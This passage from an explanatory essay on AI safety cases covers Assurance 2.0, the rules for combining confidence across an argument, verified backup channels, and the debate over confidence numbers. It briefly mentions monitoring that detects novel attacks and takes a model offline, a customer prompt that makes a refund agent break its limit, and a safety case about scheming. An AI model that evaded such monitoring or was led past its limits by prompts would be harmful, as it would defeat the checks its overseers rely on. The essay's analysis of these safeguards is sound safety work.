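In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), software safety specialists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a method for handling such doubts. Writers build the argument from a few standard kinds of step. Each step must be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims and the side-claim are true, the claim above them must also be true. Any uncertainty must then appear in a claim that a reviewer can challenge.

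Evidence enters the argument in two stages, first as a "measured" claim about what the evidence is, then as a "useful" claim about what it means for the system. For a formal proof, the measured claim might be that Lean accepted a proof of a certain theorem from its three standard axioms. Few people would dispute that. The useful claim might be that the deployed server never releases an uncleared answer. To get from the first claim to the second, a reviewer has to accept the rest of the trusted base.

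Reviewers check the logic and look for defeaters before they consider any numbers. The claim a defeater attacks, and every claim above it, counts as unsupported until someone refutes the defeater or accepts it as a small remaining doubt. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) sets the demanding goal that, once the case is finished, no credible new information would change the decision.

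Accepting a remaining doubt means judging that its likelihood and possible harm are small. Barrett and colleagues found this hard to do for the cyber safety case. Suppose a doubt remains about whether monitoring would spot a novel attack in time. Accepting that doubt requires estimating the harm from a kind of attack nobody has thought of yet.

### How doubts add up

Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence for one small part of that case, the seven-day limit for detecting a novel attack and taking the model offline. This part rests on three narrower claims, which are that monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days of detection, and the model goes offline within one day after that. Each claim needs evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is enough, and one more side-claim joins the three claims. All seven of these components must hold.

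Assurance 2.0 originally offered two rules for combining them. The product rule comes from the definition of conditional probability. The chance that A and B are both true is the chance of A times the chance of B given A, and if the two are independent, the chance of B given A is simply the chance of B. For seven independent components with confidences c₁ to c₇, this gives

```
confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × c₇
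```

The sum-of-doubts rule starts from the ways the argument could fail. Doubt is 1 minus confidence, and the argument fails if at least one component is false. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, because the sum counts cases where two happen together more than once. So

```
doubt ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + d₇
```

The two sides are equal only if no two components can be false together. The rule holds whether or not the components are independent, although Barrett and colleagues describe it as assuming independence. It is therefore the safer rule when nobody knows how the components are related.

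If every component has the same confidence c, 95% confidence overall requires:

```
product:        c⁷ = 0.95            so c = 0.95^(1/7)   = 0.9927
sum of doubts:  7 × (1 − c) = 0.05   so c = 1 − 0.05/7   = 0.9929
```

Both rules require about 99.3% for each component. The results are close because, when doubts are small, two components are very unlikely to be false together. With 95% for each component, the product rule gives 70% overall and the sum of doubts gives at least 65%. These figures are for a small fragment of a safety case. An argument with 50 components would need about 99.9% for each.

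No panel of experts, human or simulated, could show that 99.3% confidence in its judgement is justified. A judge who is right 99.3% of the time makes about one mistake in 140 statements. To be 95% sure that the error rate is no higher than that, an organiser would have to score about 420 such statements and find no mistakes. The panels in Cooke's 49 studies had only about 12 test questions each.

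Barrett and colleagues also tried lower figures, chosen for illustration. With the side-claims about evidence included, these gave 48% for detection, 81% for revision and 56% for removal. The doubts add up to 115%, so the sum-of-doubts rule guarantees no minimum above zero. Multiplying the three figures gives 22%, or about 20% with the last side-claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) returned to this example in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* and argued that the product is exact here, because each claim already assumes that the previous stage has happened. For example, staff have five days to revise the safety case after a detection. They are right about the chance that every stage meets its own deadline. But the seven-day limit can still be met when a stage is late. If detection takes two days and revision takes three, the model can still be offline by the sixth day, so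 even the product understates confidence that the seven-day limit will be met.

Multiplying the confidences also gives too low a figure when components share a cause. The same staff and budget may support detection, revision and removal, so if one stage works well, the others probably will too. With seven components at 95% each, the confidence that all of them hold could be anywhere from 65%, if no two can fail together, to 95%, if they all fail together or not at all. It cannot be higher than the confidence in the weakest component.

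That ceiling matters most when one of the components is a proof. Suppose the safety case for the filtered server depends on three claims, and the developer is 99.99% confident that the proof is valid, 98% confident that the formal model matches the deployed server, and 90% confident that the filter recognises dangerous answers. If the claims are independent, overall confidence is 88.2%. Making the proof certain would add less than 0.01 percentage points, while raising confidence in the filter to 95% would add almost five. A developer who already has a checked proof should therefore work on the filter next.

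### How judgement limits a proof

Many safety claims contain a probability, such as "the server releases an uncleared answer at most once in 10,000 requests". To work out how likely a failure is, a reviewer has to combine that probability with their confidence that the claim is true.

Bishop and colleagues published a simple worst-case answer in 2011. Let y be the highest failure rate the claim allows, and let x be the reviewer's doubt about the claim. With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and the chance of failure on the next request is at most y. With probability x it is false, and then nothing rules out a system that fails every time. So

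```
chance of failure ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy
```

For a guarantee of one in 10,000 and a doubt of 1%, the bound is about one failure in 99 requests, roughly a hundred times weaker than the guarantee alone. A stronger guarantee would hardly help, because the bound would still be 1% even if y were zero. To lower the bound to one in 1,000 with the same guarantee, the reviewer would need to be 99.91% confident in it.

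A formal proof can make y zero, but x includes all the doubts about the specification and the rest of the trusted base, and people have to estimate x by judgement. A reviewer who is 99% sure that a specification covers the real danger therefore cannot claim a failure rate below 1% from the proof alone, no matter how many independent checkers have accepted the proof.

The worst case is sometimes realistic, as with the Wi-Fi handshake, where a nearby attacker could exploit the gap in the proof at will. Often, though, a system with a faulty specification would still work most of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby give a more general formula, in which an estimate r of the failure rate when the argument is wrong takes the place of the 1:

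```
chance of failure = (1 − x) × y + x × r
```

If separate tests show that the server fails at most once in 100 requests even when the specification is wrong, then r is 0.01 and the chance of failure drops to about one in 5,000, some 50 times lower than the worst case. The tests did not have to be especially good, but they do have to be separate, because testers who used the faulty specification to decide what counted as a failure would miss the same failures as the proof.

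The bound also helps a developer choose how much to claim. Barrett and colleagues describe this choice but give no calculation for it. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident that a system never causes a certain harm, and 99% confident that it does so on at most 1% of occasions. The second claim sounds less reassuring, but it is the better basis for a decision because its worst-case probability of harm is about 2%, compared with 5% for the first.

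### A verified backup

Proof and judgement combine much better when a verified component backs up another. The standard example is a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two ordinary channels to find how often both fail, because the same difficult situations may cause both to fail. If each fails on one occasion in 1,000 and these are the same occasions, the pair also fails once in 1,000, not once in a million as multiplying would suggest.

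Littlewood and Rushby found a way round this in 2012. For one of the channels, they replaced the failure rate with the probability of perfection, which is the degree of belief that it will never fail in the way its specification forbids. Suppose a complex channel fails on one occasion in 1,000, and engineers are 99% sure that a simple, verified channel is perfect. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple channel is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, which doesn't change with the situation that happens to arise, so this multiplication is valid:

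```
chance of system failure ≤ 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001
```

The result is an upper limit because it assumes that an imperfect backup fails every time it is needed.

A company could use this design for the AI agent that issues refunds. The language model has learned to stay within the refund limit but exceeds it on one request in 1,000. A few verified lines of code in the payment system block any refund above the limit, and the company is 99% sure that they are perfect. By the same calculation, an excessive refund goes through at most once in 100,000 requests.

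This figure holds only for the kind of requests the company used to measure the model's failure rate, so multiplying is much safer for accidents than for attacks. If a customer finds a prompt that always makes the model break the limit, that rate rises from 0.001 to 1, and the company is relying on the payment system alone, which has a 1% chance of being imperfect.

A shared mistake also defeats the multiplication. Someone might have recorded the limit as $5,000 instead of $500, after which one team trained and tested the model on the wrong figure while another verified the payment system against it. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a third number, C, the chance of a fault that defeats both channels:

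```
chance of system failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × 0.001 × 0.01
```

If C is only 0.001, the result is 0.00101, which is no better than the model alone. The benefit of the backup therefore depends on a judgement about what the two channels have in common, and the obvious thing to check is their specifications.

Even when the multiplication is valid, the average can mislead. A rate of one in 100,000 means an average of ten excessive refunds over a million requests, and that average combines a 99% chance of none with a 1% chance of up to 1,000. A business can insure itself against that, but if each failure could kill people, the decision-maker needs to see both the probability and the possible number of failures.

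The probability of perfection has another advantage for systems that run for a long time. A server that fails on average once in 10,000 requests is almost certain to fail at least once in a million. But if a server has a 99% chance of being perfect, it has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however many requests it receives.

Testing can raise this probability. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a program is perfect, and believe that an imperfect version would fail once in 1,000 requests. After 5,000 tests without a failure, they should be 99.9% sure. But if an imperfect version would fail only once in a million requests, perhaps because a rare phrase triggers the fault, they should still be only about 90% sure after the same tests.

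### Testing and proof as two legs of one argument

Two kinds of evidence can also support the same claim, and safety engineers call each one a leg of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which testing makes reviewers 95% confident that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code makes them 90% confident. If the weaknesses of the two methods are independent, reviewers can multiply the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% to get 0.5%, which raises their confidence to 99.5%.

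A shared cause of failure weakens an argument in which each leg is there in case the other is wrong, whereas it makes an argument stronger than the product rule implies when every component has to hold. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, two legs at 49% each give 74% together if they are independent, but without that assumption the figure could be anything from 49% to 98%.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow for possible overlap between the legs by adding a side-claim that the legs are different enough. If reviewers are 90% confident in this side-claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.6%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. This figure is too low because the calculation treats the whole argument as worthless if the legs overlap, even though the test evidence would remain. If confidence is 99.5% when the legs are different and 95% when they overlap,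 the overall figure is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

In 2007, Littlewood and Wright studied the combination of testing and proof using a Bayesian belief network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain facts affect which others. A computer can use the network to work out what each new piece of evidence implies. In one fairly plausible example, adding a proof to the tests cut the remaining doubt to a third. They also found cases in which an entirely favourable second leg of the argument lowered confidence in the claim. They took no position on how often this happens when experts assess real systems.

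It can happen when both legs rely on the same assumption and a success in one makes that assumption look less likely. For example, suppose a team has tested a program, found no failures, and is 95% sure that the program's specification is adequate. If the specification is adequate, the team puts the chance that the program is safe at 99%. If the specification is too weak, the team puts that chance at 50%, because the testers used the specification to decide what counted as a failure and so the clean results mean little. The team's overall confidence that the program is safe is 96.6%.

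An AI system then proves in one day that the program meets the specification. The team knows that the AI system can do this for about 30% of adequate specifications but for all weak ones, because weak ones are easier to satisfy. The quick proof therefore suggests that the specification may be weak, and the team's confidence that it is adequate should fall from 95% to 85%. Even if the proof guarantees that the program is safe whenever the specification is adequate, overall confidence in the program's safety drops to 92.5%.

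The proof is still useful in this example because it shows the team where to look. If reviewers test the specification with deliberately wrong programs and it rules them all out, confidence will recover and probably end up higher than before.

Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar conclusion with their own network. Its uncertain facts include the correctness of the specification and of the test oracle, which decides whether each output counts as correct. With the numbers they chose, an incorrect system passes its tests 33% of the time, mainly because the oracle is poor. If engineers first confirm that the specification is clear enough to test against, this falls to 13%, and the doubt about a system that has passed falls from 0.51% to 0.15%. They admit that they made up the numbers, but the exercise shows that a developer whose argument has two legs can gain more by checking what the legs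 share than by adding a third.

### Proofs about the safety argument itself

A proof checker could check the safety argument itself as well as the software it describes. In papers from 2010 and 2013, Rushby proposed writing as much of a safety case as possible in formal logic. When human reviewers are satisfied with a document, they add an axiom stating that it is good enough for its purpose. The proof checker then confirms that the top-level claim follows from the axioms.

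Rushby argued mainly that expert attention is scarce. If a computer checks the logic, people can concentrate on questions that need them, such as whether a list of dangers is complete. Reviewers could also remove an assumption and see where the proof fails, which is very hard to do by reading hundreds of pages. Rushby had seen theorem provers find subtle flaws in his own proofs, and suspected that safety cases contain similar ones. He called his proposals speculative and said that only experiments could show whether they work.

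Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* surveyed 20 papers that proposed formalising assurance arguments in some way, and found none with substantial evidence of a benefit. He objects that proof checkers catch errors of form, such as using a conclusion as its own premise, while the known errors in safety cases are mostly errors of meaning. An earlier review of three real safety arguments found 45 fallacies of seven types, none of them purely a matter of form. The most common were giving reasons that do not support the claim (16 cases) and using language misleadingly (ten).

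Graydon illustrates the problem with a short computer program. From the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, the program derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The logic is valid, but "bank" has a different meaning in each premise. AI safety cases can easily contain the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues warn in a checklist that "uplift", the help a model gives an attacker, may have a stricter meaning near the top of an argument than in the claims below, and a proof checker would treat the two meanings as the same.

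Graydon also doubts that reviewers can judge the premises separately and leave the logic to a computer, because whether evidence is good enough depends on its role in the argument. A measurement of how long a task takes without interruptions may be fine for one claim and useless for another. Fewer people can read an argument written in formal logic, and those who need to read it include managers and mechanical engineers. If they misunderstand it, formalisation could make a system less safe.

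DeepMind's scheming case supports Graydon's view. Its three steps were logically valid, so a proof checker would have accepted them. The weaknesses that the outside reviewers found were in the premises.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) proposes using a logic-programming engine to check the content of Assurance 2.0 cases as well as their form. That could catch more errors, but only if someone has described the relevant facts in the engine's language. AI systems can now do much of this translation, which weakens the objection that it takes too much work. But they make mistakes, as they did in the benchmarks for translating mathematics into Lean, so somebody still has to compare the formal version with the original.

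Rushby's proposal seems most useful for keeping a long argument consistent as it changes. If a developer updates a model every month, a program could quickly list every claim that depended on last month's test results. That would save work even if nobody treated a computer's acceptance of the argument as evidence that it is sound.

### The dispute over confidence numbers

Safety specialists disagree about whether to calculate confidence in a safety case. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 techniques. Most of the techniques' designers had offered a single worked example with a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway varied those examples and got implausible results from nine of the 12 techniques. They had no suitable example for the other three.

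In one example of these failures, which Bloomfield and Rushby retell, a system is safe if the developers have eliminated every hazard on a list. Cutting confidence that the list is complete from 85% to 0.01% lowered the calculated confidence in safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%. In another example, confidence is 95% in one claim and 50% in a second, for an average of 72.5%. Dividing the stronger claim into ten parts, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything new about the system.

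Graydon and Holloway found little experimental evidence for the techniques. In a study of one technique, 31 master's students assessed short arguments, and the technique's results differed from their judgements by about as much as the students' own answers differed when they repeated a question. That is encouraging, but the researchers had tuned the technique on the same students' answers. For another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed it would make assessments more accurate, but they had only watched a presentation about it.

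In interviews with 19 practitioners who assess safety cases, the most common ways of gaining confidence were peer review, looking for defeaters and working through checklists. The practitioners preferred such methods to numerical ones, and some doubted that calculated results were trustworthy.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the implausible results mostly come from applying numbers to arguments that should already have failed. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers would reject a case before doing any calculation if its list of hazards was almost certainly incomplete. This reply works for the extreme examples, but less well for ordinary ones. A claim rated at 60% is neither clearly true nor clearly false, and the same people decide both whether it passes the logical check and what number it gets.

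They no longer recommend the product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use, because both give very low figures for any large argument and take little account of how it is built. Their new method chooses a formula according to how the claims are related. The choice makes an enormous difference, as their own example of three claims at 90%, 85% and 80% shows:

| How the three claims support the one above | Calculation | Confidence |
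|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how they are related | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| All must hold, and each depends on the ones before | Product of conditional figures (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers an equal and separate part of the possible circumstances | Average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but they overlap completely | Highest figure | 90% |
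| Each supports the whole claim, and their doubts are independent | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

Choosing the row is a judgement, and it matters more here than any of the three numbers. The average is especially easy to misuse because it gives the chance that a system copes with whichever circumstance arises next, not the chance that it copes with all of them. The top claim in the cyber safety case needs the model to be harmless for both conventional and novel attacks. If reviewers are 95% confident about one and 50% about the other, the average is 72.5%, but their confidence that both hold cannot be above 50%.

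*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes a method that divides each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and carries all three through the argument instead of a single number. A reader can then tell a claim with strong evidence on both sides from one with hardly any evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such methods unsuitable for Assurance 2.0, because reviewers should have dealt with disbelief by resolving the defeaters before any calculation starts.

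Describing likelihood in words also has problems. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. Anthropic's grades, such as "somewhat unlikely", could be misunderstood in the same way. Trusting numbers did harm before the Challenger disaster, when managers relied on risk estimates while engineers were seriously worried about how the seals would behave in the cold.

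The most defensible use of confidence numbers is to compare arguments. SRI's *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, slides about a software tool for Assurance 2.0, presents the numbers as a way for assessors to keep track of the weak and strong parts of an argument, and to compare arguments for systems that need different levels of assurance. It rules out using them for overall decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the numbers can show where more effort would help most.

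Confidence figures need care even when they are used only to compare safety cases. As Barrett and colleagues point out, when all the claims must hold, each additional uncertain claim lowers the overall confidence. If one company writes down 50 side-claims and a competitor leaves out 40 of them, the competitor's case will score higher even though it deserves less trust. A regulator who ranked companies by these figures would therefore reward them for leaving out doubts. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the figures by hand to allow for this, but that makes the result more subjective.

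Comparing versions of the same argument avoids this problem. In the seven-day example, the product of the figures for detection, revision and removal was 22%. Certainty about detection would raise it to 45%, certainty about removal to 39%, and certainty about revision to 27%. The developer should therefore work on detection first, unless it is much harder to improve. That advice depends only on detection having the lowest of the three figures, so it would still hold with errors large enough to make the 22% meaningless.
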